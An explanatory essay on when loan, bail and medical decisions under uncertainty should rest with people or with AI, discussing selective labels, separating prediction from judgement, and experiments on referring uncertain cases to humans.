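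Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes gave substantially different chances of recovery to patients whose outcomes were unknown. Someone choosing a model by the usual test would have missed this difference, which affects the patients for whom the decision is hardest. When the researchers adjusted their own model to bring it closer to the specialists' estimates, it generally became less accurate on patients with known outcomes. The specialists may have been mistaken, or the two groups of patients may differ, but the records aren't enough to tell which.

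### Bail in New York

The best-known attempt to compare people with an algorithm under selective labels is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studies how judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. It uses data on arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including about 758,000 cases that required a decision about release. For defendants whom the judge released, the records show whether they later missed a court date or were arrested again.

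The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. They relied partly on the more or less random assignment of cases to New York judges within a given courtroom and shift, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. To compare the model with judges using only known outcomes, researchers can take the defendants whom lenient judges released, have the model choose some of them to jail until as many are jailed as under a strict judge, and see whether the remaining defendants do better than those the strict judge released. This is a fair test of the model as a second filter, but it doesn't show how the model would do with defendants whom every judge jailed.

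In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. No court tried the policy. The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judges jailed, and there is no record of what they would have done if released, so the estimates rest on assumptions about them.

The main objection is that judges know and want things that aren't in the data. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, a judge may respond to a defendant's demeanour, which the model has no data on. Demeanour could be a useful clue or a distraction. Judges may also care about racial inequality, or care more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

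Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They report that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for a judge with those aims, but not for one who released a man because he would have lost his job if jailed.

In a later study of the same data, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) addressed the objection more generally by asking whether any aims and private information could explain a judge's choices. If a judge weighs needless jail against a missed court date in the same way for all defendants of the same race and age group, she has a single risk threshold for them, say a 40% chance of not appearing. Whatever she noticed in court, the defendants she releases from any part of that group should then miss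 court no more than 40% of the time on average, and those she jails would have missed it at least 40% of the time.

Now suppose the people she released from the riskiest tenth missed court 45% of the time, and the results of more lenient judges imply that those she jailed from the safest tenth would have missed it at most 30% of the time. Her threshold would have to be both at least 45% and at most 30%, which is impossible. No permitted aims can explain her decisions, so she must be misjudging the risks.

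Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided about 243,000 in total. At least 20% of the judges failed, because they treated safe and risky defendants more alike than the evidence warranted. In a simulation, a statistical rule that replaced those judges did at least as well as they had, under a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed hearing.

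This is probably the strongest evidence that judges make mistakes which their extra knowledge cannot excuse, but it depends on limiting which details of a case can affect a judge's aims. Some limit is unavoidable, because a judge whose aims could vary with every detail could justify any decision. The study lets aims depend on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge is a felony. A judge might be lenient with single parents of small children because jailing them does more harm, but they may also be more likely to miss court, and the test could count her leniency as an error. The results also predate New York's 2019 reform of its bail law. The other judges passed only in the sense that some set of aims and private facts could explain their decisions.

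### When one rule wins regardless

The newest work is about when a comparison can be made without the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine whether any algorithm could be more accurate for each of two groups of people than the one already in use, without being less fair. Fairness here means granting loans to the two groups at similar rates. If no such algorithm exists, the existing one is on the "frontier".

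To find out, they fill in every missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour. Anyone it would refuse counts as a defaulter, and anyone it would accept counts as a repayer. If another algorithm is still more accurate for both groups, the existing one isn't on the frontier whatever the truth is. Liu and colleagues prove that a single replacement then beats it under every possible set of missing outcomes, so nobody has to guess which set is true before choosing the replacement. They choose the one with the largest guaranteed gain:

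maximise over a the minimum, over all λ and both groups g, of L_g(a*, λ) − L_g(a, λ).

Here a* is the existing algorithm, a is any alternative that is at least as fair, λ is one way of filling in the missing outcomes, and L_g is the share of group g that an algorithm gets wrong. This is the maxmin rule again, applied to the possible values of the missing outcomes instead of Gilboa and Schmeidler's probabilities.

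The lender can use the same reasoning with its own payoffs. Look at the 50 loans that the officers granted and the AI would have refused. Only 35 borrowers repaid, so these loans lost 35 × 10 − 15 × 40 = −250. If the lender lets the AI refuse loans that the officers would grant, but not grant loans that they would refuse, it earns 3,250 where the officers alone earned 3,000. None of the 400 missing outcomes can change that. (Fifty loans are too few to be sure that the pattern would continue, but that is ordinary sampling error, and more loans would reduce it.)

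Without further assumptions, this kind of proof can only support stricter decisions. A lender can confirm that an AI was right to refuse more people, and a bail court can confirm that it was right to jail more defendants, but neither can confirm that it was right to accept or release more. An institution that let an AI decide only where it had such proof would therefore refuse or jail more people than before.

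Liu and colleagues' results are narrower than the lender's question in other ways. Without assumptions about why outcomes are missing, their method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and treats all errors as equally bad. It also requires some observed successes and failures for every type of applicant, which excludes New Hampshire's murder defendants. To get a single estimate instead of a range, they too must assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance. The algorithm they start with uses only recorded data, so the theorem doesn't establish whether an AI is better than an officer who knows things that aren't in the file. The paper is a preliminary version, and its software and applications to real data are still to come.

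### If nobody can verify the AI

One argument for leaving final decisions with people is that, because of these gaps, nobody can show that the AI would be right about the applicants whom the officers refused, and people shouldn't hand decisions to a party whose decisions they can't check.

Nobody can check the officers' decisions on those applicants either. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted in 2018 that under selective labels, we can't assess the accuracy of humans or machines on the cases without outcomes. Of the 1,000 decisions the lender's officers made, 540 were certainly right, 60 were certainly wrong, and 400 were refusals that nobody can score. The officers were therefore right between 54% and 94% of the time. By the same method, the AI was right between 52% and 92% of the time. The officers' 90% repayment rate covers only the loans they granted, so it doesn't give them a track record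 on refused applicants that the AI lacks.

If the AI had been deciding for ten years and somebody proposed giving the job to officers, the outcomes would be missing for the applicants the AI had refused. Nobody could verify that the officers would be right about those applicants, so by the same argument the AI should keep the job. This reasoning is a case for keeping the current decision-maker, whether that is a person or an AI. It may be sensible when change is expensive or hard to undo, but it only supports caution about change, and it would count against people wherever software already decides.

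Its first premise is also too strong as a general claim. The lender can check the AI's judgment on the 50 loans that the officers granted and the AI would have refused, and Rambachan and Ludwig could identify mistakes by judges without knowing what every jailed defendant would have done. Where the ranges overlap, as they do for the 150 applicants, neither the officers nor the AI has been shown to be more accurate, so the lender will have to choose between them on other grounds.

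Having many loan officers decide has one advantage when outcomes are missing. Officers differ, so the generous ones approve some applicants whom the strict ones would refuse, and the lender learns whether those applicants repay. A lender that gives every decision to one AI with one threshold loses that evidence, and an error in the AI then affects every similar applicant. However, the lender could also get such evidence by having the AI grant a few loans at random that it would otherwise refuse.

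## Whether prediction can be separated from judgement

A lender that can't show whether its officers or its AI would be right more often might still keep the officers because it believes that AI can predict but only people can judge. The strength of this reason depends on whether prediction can be separated from judgement.

### When prediction makes judgement more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues built a small model to find out how prediction and judgement affect each other. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either more than S or less. She doesn't know which of two states the world is in, or whether the risky action would pay more than S in each state. She can learn the state from a prediction, but to learn the payoffs she has to think about one state at a time. Thinking delays the decision, which reduces the value of whatever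 she gains from it.

Suppose a borrower has stopped paying, and it is equally likely that he lost his job or that he is ill. The loan officer can sell the debt for 6 or give him more time, which would be worth either 10 or nothing. Before she thinks about what more time would be worth in each case, she sees an even chance of 10 or nothing in both. Giving him more time is therefore worth 5 on average, so she sells the debt.

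Telling her the cause doesn't change her decision, because more time is still worth 5 on average. Prediction without judgement is therefore useless here. If she can work out both payoffs instantly but doesn't know the cause, she gives more time only when it is right for both causes, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise she sells, and she averages 7. If she also knows the cause, she gives more time whenever it is right for that cause, which happens half the time, and she averages 8.

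Most people think neither instantly nor hopelessly slowly. Let k be the share of the payoff that is left after the delay of thinking through one cause. (In the model, k = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), where λ is the chance that one period of thinking succeeds and δ is what a payoff of 1 next period is worth today.)

| k | Average without prediction | Average with prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
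| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.70, she thinks too slowly for thinking to be worth the wait. At 0.80, it is worth the wait only if she knows which cause to think about. Up to about 0.94, better judgement increases what she gains from prediction, so economists would call the two complements. Above that, she would think through both causes if she had to, so prediction mainly saves her thinking that she does quickly anyway, and the two become substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model.

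The kind of judgement also matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish noticing hidden opportunities from noticing hidden costs. Suppose the lender, with 10 to gain and 40 to lose, thinks repayment and default equally likely. The loan is worth −15 on average, so the lender refuses it. If an officer notices that repayment by this borrower would also bring in other business worth 35, the average value rises to 2.5 and she grants the loan. Noticing a hidden cost would not change the decision, because the lender would already refuse.

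With an AI that always predicts repayment correctly, this reverses. The lender grants every loan that will be repaid, with or without the other business. But if an officer notices a hidden cost of 35, she can stop a loan that would lose 25 instead of gaining 10. So a lender with very good predictions should want its officers to look for reasons to refuse loans that the AI predicts will be repaid. This depends on the lender refusing loans when it has no information.

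### The same estimate with a different threshold

If the lender decides that a default costs 30 instead of 40, its threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The applicant at 0.82 gets a loan either way, but an applicant at 0.78 is now approved too, because lending to them changes from losing 1 on average to earning 1.2.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general rule that you should act if the probability is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is the cost of acting when you shouldn't and c₂ is the cost of failing to act when you should. For the lender, this threshold is 40/(40 + 10), or 30/(30 + 10) after the change. The costs are used only in this last step, so the lender can revise them without changing the AI.

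Engineers often build the relative harm of different errors into the AI's training instead. For example, they penalise a missed case of pneumonia more heavily than a false alarm because a miss is much worse. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on chest X-rays by comparing two neural networks. One was trained with pneumonia cases weighted 99 times as heavily as the rest. The other was trained without the weights, and the 99-to-1 ratio was applied to its probabilities afterwards. The second network scored better by the 99-to-1 standard in every run and at every stage of training.

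They argue that the weights distort what training rewards the network for learning. Under 99-to-1 weights, the best-scoring answer is 84% for a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Telling these two patients apart barely improves the network's score, so it learns to do so less well. Gans proves more generally that learning the probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards is at least as good for any decision that depends on the probabilities, provided that building in the costs weakens the incentive to learn in this way and a few other assumptions hold. He allows that people who find probabilities hard to use may do better with a cruder answer that has the costs built in.

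An engineer can separate prediction from judgement, and usually should. Somebody then has to specify how bad each kind of error would be, but it doesn't follow that a person has to decide each case.

### The argument from judgement

People who want to keep final decisions in human hands often rely on something like this argument:

1. Ambiguous cases turn on judgement.
2. Nobody can write judgement down in advance.
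3. If nobody can write something down, nobody can give it to a machine.
4. So people should make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

The first premise is only sometimes true. Two underwriters may agree about what a default costs but disagree about whether the applicant's biggest customer will renew its contract. That is a question of fact, and formulas have a better record than experts on such questions. Other cases do depend on judgement. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, points out that judges may care about deterrence and retribution, which an estimate of reoffending leaves out. It also lists fatigue among the influences on judges that carry little or no information, so when a judge departs from the prediction in a hard case, the reason may be either deterrence or fatigue.

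Whether the second premise is true depends on what "judgement" means, and Agrawal and his co-authors have used the word in two ways. In the 2019 model, judgement is working out payoffs, and *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) similarly describes it as putting values on consequences. People can write down much of this kind of judgement in a manual, for example "a default costs us 40". In the 2018 paper, judgement is whatever nobody can describe well enough to turn into code, such as intuition or an analogy that helps with an unfamiliar situation.

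The argument works only if both premises are true on the same meaning. On the first meaning, premise 1 is more plausible, but premise 2 is false. On the second, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is doubtful, because many ambiguous cases require only a price on default or a decision about how cautious to be.

A better version of premise 2 is that working out what to do in advance can take more effort than it is worth. Agrawal and colleagues compare programming a machine to writing a contract, and borrow an example from the economist Jean Tirole. A buyer and a seller could easily have tied their price to the price of oil, but the idea may never have occurred to them. Similarly, a lender could work out in advance what to do about a beekeeper who wants to borrow against next year's honey, but it isn't worth the trouble until a beekeeper applies.

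This gives people a role, though perhaps not in the most ambiguous cases. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations, because somebody has already worked out the best response to each of them. Machines may also handle the rarest and least predictable ones. If nobody can do better there than a standard default, such as "refuse", software can apply it as well as a person can. People would then handle the situations in between, which an AI can identify but for which nobody has yet decided what to do.

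Premise 3 is false, and the same paper has a good counterexample. We recognise familiar faces easily but can't explain how we do it, so nobody could write the method down for a computer. Machine learning doesn't need the explanation, because it can learn from photographs labelled with names.

### Predicting what people would decide

AI might also learn judgement from data, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest at the end of their 2018 paper. Each time a loan officer sees a hidden cost and refuses a loan that the AI recommended, her refusal becomes data. After enough refusals, the AI may be able to predict when she would refuse. Records of decisions are also more complete than repayment records, because every application gets a decision, even if it never has a repayment outcome.

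Agrawal and colleagues see three obstacles to AI learning. Some situations are too rare to learn from, such as American presidential elections, which come only every four years. Privacy may keep relevant facts out of the data. And an officer who expects the AI to replace her has a reason to teach it badly.

Much of the recent evidence on predicting individuals comes from surveys. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers to new ones. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions was only 0.20. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.748. It scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts such as age, religion and income, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.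 Random answers scored 0.629.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a test in which digital twins, models meant to answer as particular people would, were about 72% accurate. That is roughly 88% as accurate as people are when repeating their own earlier answers. A model can achieve much of that accuracy by knowing how people in general answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, likewise concludes that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured the individual.

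A loan officer may be much easier to predict than these people were, because she makes thousands of decisions of one kind, whereas the survey questions ranged from luxury goods to politics. I don't expect the correlation of 0.20 to carry over to loan officers, but these studies don't test whether it does.

An officer's own inconsistency also limits how well anyone could predict her. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people, in two online studies, which of two invented patients should get a kidney. They repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. One pair set a patient who would gain 25 years of life against another who would gain 20 but had waited longer and would be able to work more. People split 63% to 37% on that pair, and on average each person departed from their own usual choice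 14% of the time. The figure was around 10–18% across the controversial pairs in both studies, and 1% or less for the uncontroversial pairs in the second. Someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their usual choice roughly 40% of the time.

If a person picks the first patient 86% of the time and the second otherwise, for no reason recorded in the file, the best prediction is the first patient every time. An AI that made this prediction would be wrong about her 14% of the time and more consistent than she is. The added consistency is an improvement if she changed her mind on a whim, but perhaps not if she had reconsidered. The participants weren't transplant doctors and their choices affected no real patients, so professionals may be more consistent. However, the participants were least consistent on the choices they found difficult, which are the ones people should make according to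 the argument from judgement.

### The right to decide

Even an AI that predicted an officer perfectly might lack the standing to decide, meaning the right to have its choice count. A woman may know exactly how her husband will vote, but she can't cast his ballot. A surgeon has to ask a patient before operating, even if he could never be wrong about her answer, because it is her body. Uncertainty about what people want also gives an AI a reason to ask them, but unlike the patient's right to decide, that reason weakens as the AI's predictions improve.

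When a patient is in a coma, the best anyone can do may be to predict what he would have wanted, and doctors often ask his relatives. The relatives may predict this badly, and an AI might conceivably do better. It wouldn't follow that the AI should replace them, because they may have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on their accuracy.

Standing gives the loan officer a much weaker claim to decide than it gives the patient. The money belongs to the bank, and she decides only because the bank has given her the job. If the bank can delegate the decision to her, it needs some further reason not to delegate it to software. Standing is a good reason for patients to choose their own treatment and for the bank to decide what a default costs, but a weak reason for a particular employee to make the final decision on every file.

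The argument from judgement therefore supports only a narrower claim, that somebody with the right to settle the payoffs has to do so, and that a person should decide the cases where nobody has settled them and no default is adequate. Once the bank has settled on 40, the applicant at 0.82 doesn't need a person's decision unless an officer has information that the AI lacks.

### Choosing what to predict

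Separating prediction from judgement is also a problem on the AI's side, because people make value choices when they decide what the AI measures and predicts. An organisation may still describe its AI as only measuring or predicting.

Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, gives the example of university admissions. An AI can learn from past students to predict an applicant's grades fairly well. But a university also wants graduates who will be inspiring, successful and ethical, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to those qualities. If it admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, it has made a judgement about its purpose, perhaps without noticing. Prat says this might be tempting because an admissions office that aims for high grades is easier to assess than one that aims to further the university's long-term reputation.

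The lender also has to choose what the AI should predict. Suppose that of 100 applicants like the one at 0.82, 74 would pay on time, 8 would pay late but in full, and 18 would default. An AI that predicts repayment in full gives this applicant 0.82, while one that predicts repayment on time gives him 0.74, and at a threshold of 0.80 he doesn't get the loan. Both predictions are correct. A careful lender would recalculate the threshold for the second AI, but it would first have to decide how bad a late payment is.

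Choosing the inputs can involve judgement too. If the lender records missed rent but not rent paid on time, a tenant's record can only count against him.

### A cut-off of one per cent

The 99-to-1 ratio for pneumonia implies a cut-off of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI scores 10,000 chest X-rays and a radiologist reads only the scans that score above the cut-off. The hospital says that the AI measures and the radiologist decides. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the AI is calibrated and 140 of the patients have pneumonia.

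| A missed case is as bad as | Cut-off | Scans the radiologist reads | Pneumonia cases among the unread scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 false alarms | 0.5% | 3,000 | 14 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 1,500 | 26 |
| 49 false alarms | 2% | 500 | 40 |

At the 1% cut-off, nobody reads 8,500 of the scans. The final decision for those patients is not to investigate, and the radiologist has no part in it. She may also have little part in some of the other 1,500 decisions, since Agrawal and colleagues show that a busy overseer can do best by leaving some decisions to the machine even where her judgement would improve them. Raising the cut-off to 2% would save her 1,000 scans but miss 14 more cases. Better X-rays might reduce the number of cases missed for each scan saved, but nobody could tell from them whether the saving justifies the missed cases.

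The person who accepted the weighting may not have thought of it as a decision about patients. Autor and colleagues note that an engineer might use 99-to-1 weights because missed cases are dangerous, because pneumonia is rare in the training data, or for both reasons. Even an engineer correcting only for rarity would change which patients get a second look. Equal weights also involve a judgement, because with a cut-off of 50%, which Gans describes as a common default, the hospital would be treating a missed pneumonia as no worse than a false alarm.

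This does not make the arrangement a bad one. If the hospital's medical board had seen the table and chosen 99 to 1, people's judgement would determine how all 10,000 scans were handled, and more consistently than if each radiologist used her own cut-off. But the board would have decided that nobody would look at the 26 patients' scans, so it would still be wrong to say that the AI only measures and the radiologist decides.

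## Whether people decide uncertain cases better than AI

The one good reason in the argument from judgement for having a person decide on the applicant at 0.82 is that a loan officer may know something the AI doesn't. Many organisations rely on this reason when they let an AI decide the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to people. They assume people will get more of the uncertain cases right than the AI would.

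The view that people decide uncertain cases better than AI assumes that people have information the AI lacks, that this information matters most where the AI is unsure, and that people use it well. If any of these assumptions is false, referring uncertain cases to people may make the decisions worse.

An officer's extra information matters most when an applicant is close to the lender's threshold, largely because of arithmetic. If the lender requires a repayment probability of at least 0.80, repayment must be at least four times as likely as default. For an applicant at 0.82, it is about 4.6 times as likely, so the officer should refuse if she learns something that is more than 1.14 times as common among defaulters as among repayers with the same file. For an applicant at 0.99, repayment is 99 times as likely as default, and she would need a fact about 25 times as common among defaulters.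 An awkward interview might be enough to refuse the first applicant, but refusing the second would probably take something like the closure of the applicant's employer.

But the arithmetic doesn't show that officers know anything useful about applicants near 0.80, or that they weigh it correctly. Weak evidence also adds little value near the threshold, even when it changes the decision, because granting and refusing earn almost the same there. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do better in practice.

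### An experiment with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested the whole argument on fact-checking. Members of the American public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without access to web search. The researchers then calibrated its probabilities. Participants saw the calibrated probability and could look things up online before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate answers also raised their chance of winning $20.

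Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements with that probability that people classify correctly after seeing x. The AI alone would answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, and would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So the most accurate policy is to

let the AI decide if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise refer the case to a person.

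If an AI is right in 90% of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.9, but people who see that probability are right in only 85% of them, the AI should decide those cases.

This also tests whether people use their information well. Someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never score below max(x, 1 − x), because she could get that score by copying the AI. Wherever V(x) is lower, people introduce more mistakes than they correct.

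In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% if they had copied the AI on every statement. But when the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to copy it. The AI should therefore decide those statements and refer the rest to people.

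Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict how accurate untried arrangements would be. They assumed that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the system treats other cases. Under that assumption, V(x) is enough to make the predictions. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each worked under several arrangements.

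| Who decides | Accuracy from first stage | Accuracy in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, and people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

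(The third row of the first stage is what participants actually scored, and the others are predictions. The figure for the AI alone is the same in both columns because it involves no participants.)

The second stage supports referring uncertain cases to people. Doing so was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide every case and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's advice. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Showing people the AI's probability for the referred cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. So nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

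People working without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people.

Even at its best, the arrangement left many mistakes, since a person who is right about 62% of the AI's most uncertain statements is still wrong about 38%. People's advantage over GPT-4o may also have depended on having a search engine, which GPT-4o lacked.

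### Why people did worse than the AI when it was confident

Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 0.5 probability of being true. The researchers estimated that this had only a modest effect on what participants found out. Participants' own overconfidence did more harm, as they were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

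Agarwal and colleagues separated two possible mistakes: trusting one's own research too much and trusting the AI too little. They estimate that correcting the first would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the second by only 0.1. People who weighed everything perfectly would have gained 2.2 points.

Professionals may make the opposite mistake. One way to describe how someone combines her own evidence with an AI's is

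log-odds of her answer = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from her own evidence,

where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the two sources are independent and the starting odds are even, both weights should be 1. For the fact-checkers, b was 0.8 and c was 1.6. An earlier experiment with professional radiologists found weights of 0.26 and 0.87, so they gave their own reading about the right weight but largely ignored the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Either way, V(x) can fall below what the AI would achieve alone.

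They also calculated that a formula combining each participant's answer with the AI's probability in the best way would be right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from referral. Once the AI decided the clear cases, a better way of combining the answers could add little accuracy.

### Answers that somebody already knew

The experiment is less informative about ambiguous cases whose outcome is not yet known, because it tested people on difficult questions with known answers. The researchers removed the roughly 3% of statements that the database labelled as having too little evidence to settle, and participants saw the correct answer a few seconds after each remaining statement.

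A loan officer waits two years to learn whether a decision was right, and a doctor who limits life support may never find out. Without outcomes, the lender would also struggle to estimate V(x) or check that its AI is calibrated.

The lender could apply the same rule to money instead of accuracy. Granting every applicant at 0.82 earns 1 per applicant, so referral is profitable only if an officer who sees the 0.82 earns more than that. Each default she prevents saves 40, and each good borrower she turns away costs 10. Her refusals make money if more than 20% of the people she refuses would have defaulted, compared with 18% of the whole group. She only has to do slightly better than refusing people at random, but the lender can't directly observe whether she does, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid.

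### The same calculation for a better model

By mid-2026 there were much better models than GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and let it search the web. Sol alone judged 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. Referring its uncertain cases to people would raise that only to an estimated 86.7%. Sol would refer 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Most of the statements Sol referred would be near the edge of the band, where people are barely more accurate than the AI.

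As the AI improves, having people decide every case becomes less accurate relative to letting the AI decide alone. On the same sample, people who decided every case with GPT-4o's advice would be right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o alone. With Sol's advice, they would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 percentage points less often than Sol alone.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated these figures by combining Sol's probabilities with the V(x) they had measured in 2024, without running a new experiment with people. This assumes that people would do as well on statements that Sol rates at 0.5 as they did on statements that GPT-4o rated at 0.5. They might do worse, because GPT-4o gave uncertain ratings to many facts that anyone could look up, whereas a statement that Sol still rates near 0.5 after a web search may be hard to check at all. If people do worse, even the small gain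 from referral is an overestimate.

Sol's apparent mistakes may matter more for ambiguous cases. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that as AI improves, a growing share of its remaining "errors" will be cases where the official answer is doubtful. Counting correct answers can't show who should decide those cases.

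### An unsure AI can still be the better judge

On a true-or-false question, an AI that is as unsure as possible is right half the time, and anyone with a little relevant knowledge can do better. When a question has many possible answers, an AI can be very unsure and still do better than people.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 members of the public on 1,886 questions. The questions covered factual knowledge, reading long documents, hard science, and spotting deception. On the test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone, so referring those questions to unaided people would have lowered accuracy.

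Participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, were right 38.3% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. But the improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had answered wrongly, the rise was only 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and showed little sign of catching its mistakes.

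Over the full test, the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a system that referred exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. The best system that Xu and colleagues tried raised it by 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from zero. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions it should refer, because it was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

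People helped on some of those questions by noticing signs of manipulation or everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. People can therefore have information that the AI lacks in cases it never refers to them because it is confidently wrong. These participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better, especially on the science questions.

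### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have a method that avoids relying on the AI's confidence alone. In "learning to defer", the system also learns from past cases how often people are right about each kind of case. It refers a case with features z when

P(person is right, given z) − c > P(AI is right, given z),

where c is the cost of a person's time. Suppose that an AI is right about 90% of self-employed applicants and officers are right about 96% of them. If an officer's time costs the equivalent of two percentage points, the system should refer self-employed applicants even though it is fairly confident about them. It should keep a group on which it is right 60% of the time if officers are right only 55% of the time.

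The rule requires records of cases that people decided and whose right answers are known. The lender has these records for the applicants its officers accepted, but not for the ones they refused. So it may learn a lot about its officers' approvals but never learn when to trust their refusals.

A system can also refer only part of a case to people. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to an AI research conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and soundness. The system then requested human ratings only for the aspects that matter most to the paper's final score and that the model's ratings leave most uncertain. It predicted the final score from both sets of ratings. With 20–30% of the human ratings, it predicted the score about as well as with all of them. However, Tan and colleagues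 treat the human ratings as the truth, so the results can't show whether the reviewers were right about the papers.

The lender might, for example, ask an officer to phone the applicant's employer and then have the AI recalculate the 0.82. The officer would supply a fact that the AI lacks, and a formula would set its weight. The formula in Grove and Meehl's electroshock study similarly combined ratings made by people. If the fact were so unusual that the AI had no past cases to learn from, the officer would still have to handle it herself.

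### When the AI says that it defers

Researchers often evaluate referral using records of what people decided without AI. This assumes that people decide a case the same way whether or not an AI referred it to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states.

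Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which might be present. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, an AI scored how likely each disease was. Some clinicians saw all its scores. For the others, the system hid the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

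The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's score was one that the system would hide.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden and case deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians both to give unneeded treatments and to miss needed ones. When the scores were hidden, clinicians gave unneeded treatments at about the same rate as without AI, but they still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. The message seems to have made them less likely to treat, although they had received no information from the AI about the disease.

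Some of them may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, although each had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Others may have concentrated on the diseases whose scores they could see. Similarly, a loan officer who takes "referred" as a warning may refuse applicants she would have approved if their files had reached her without that label.

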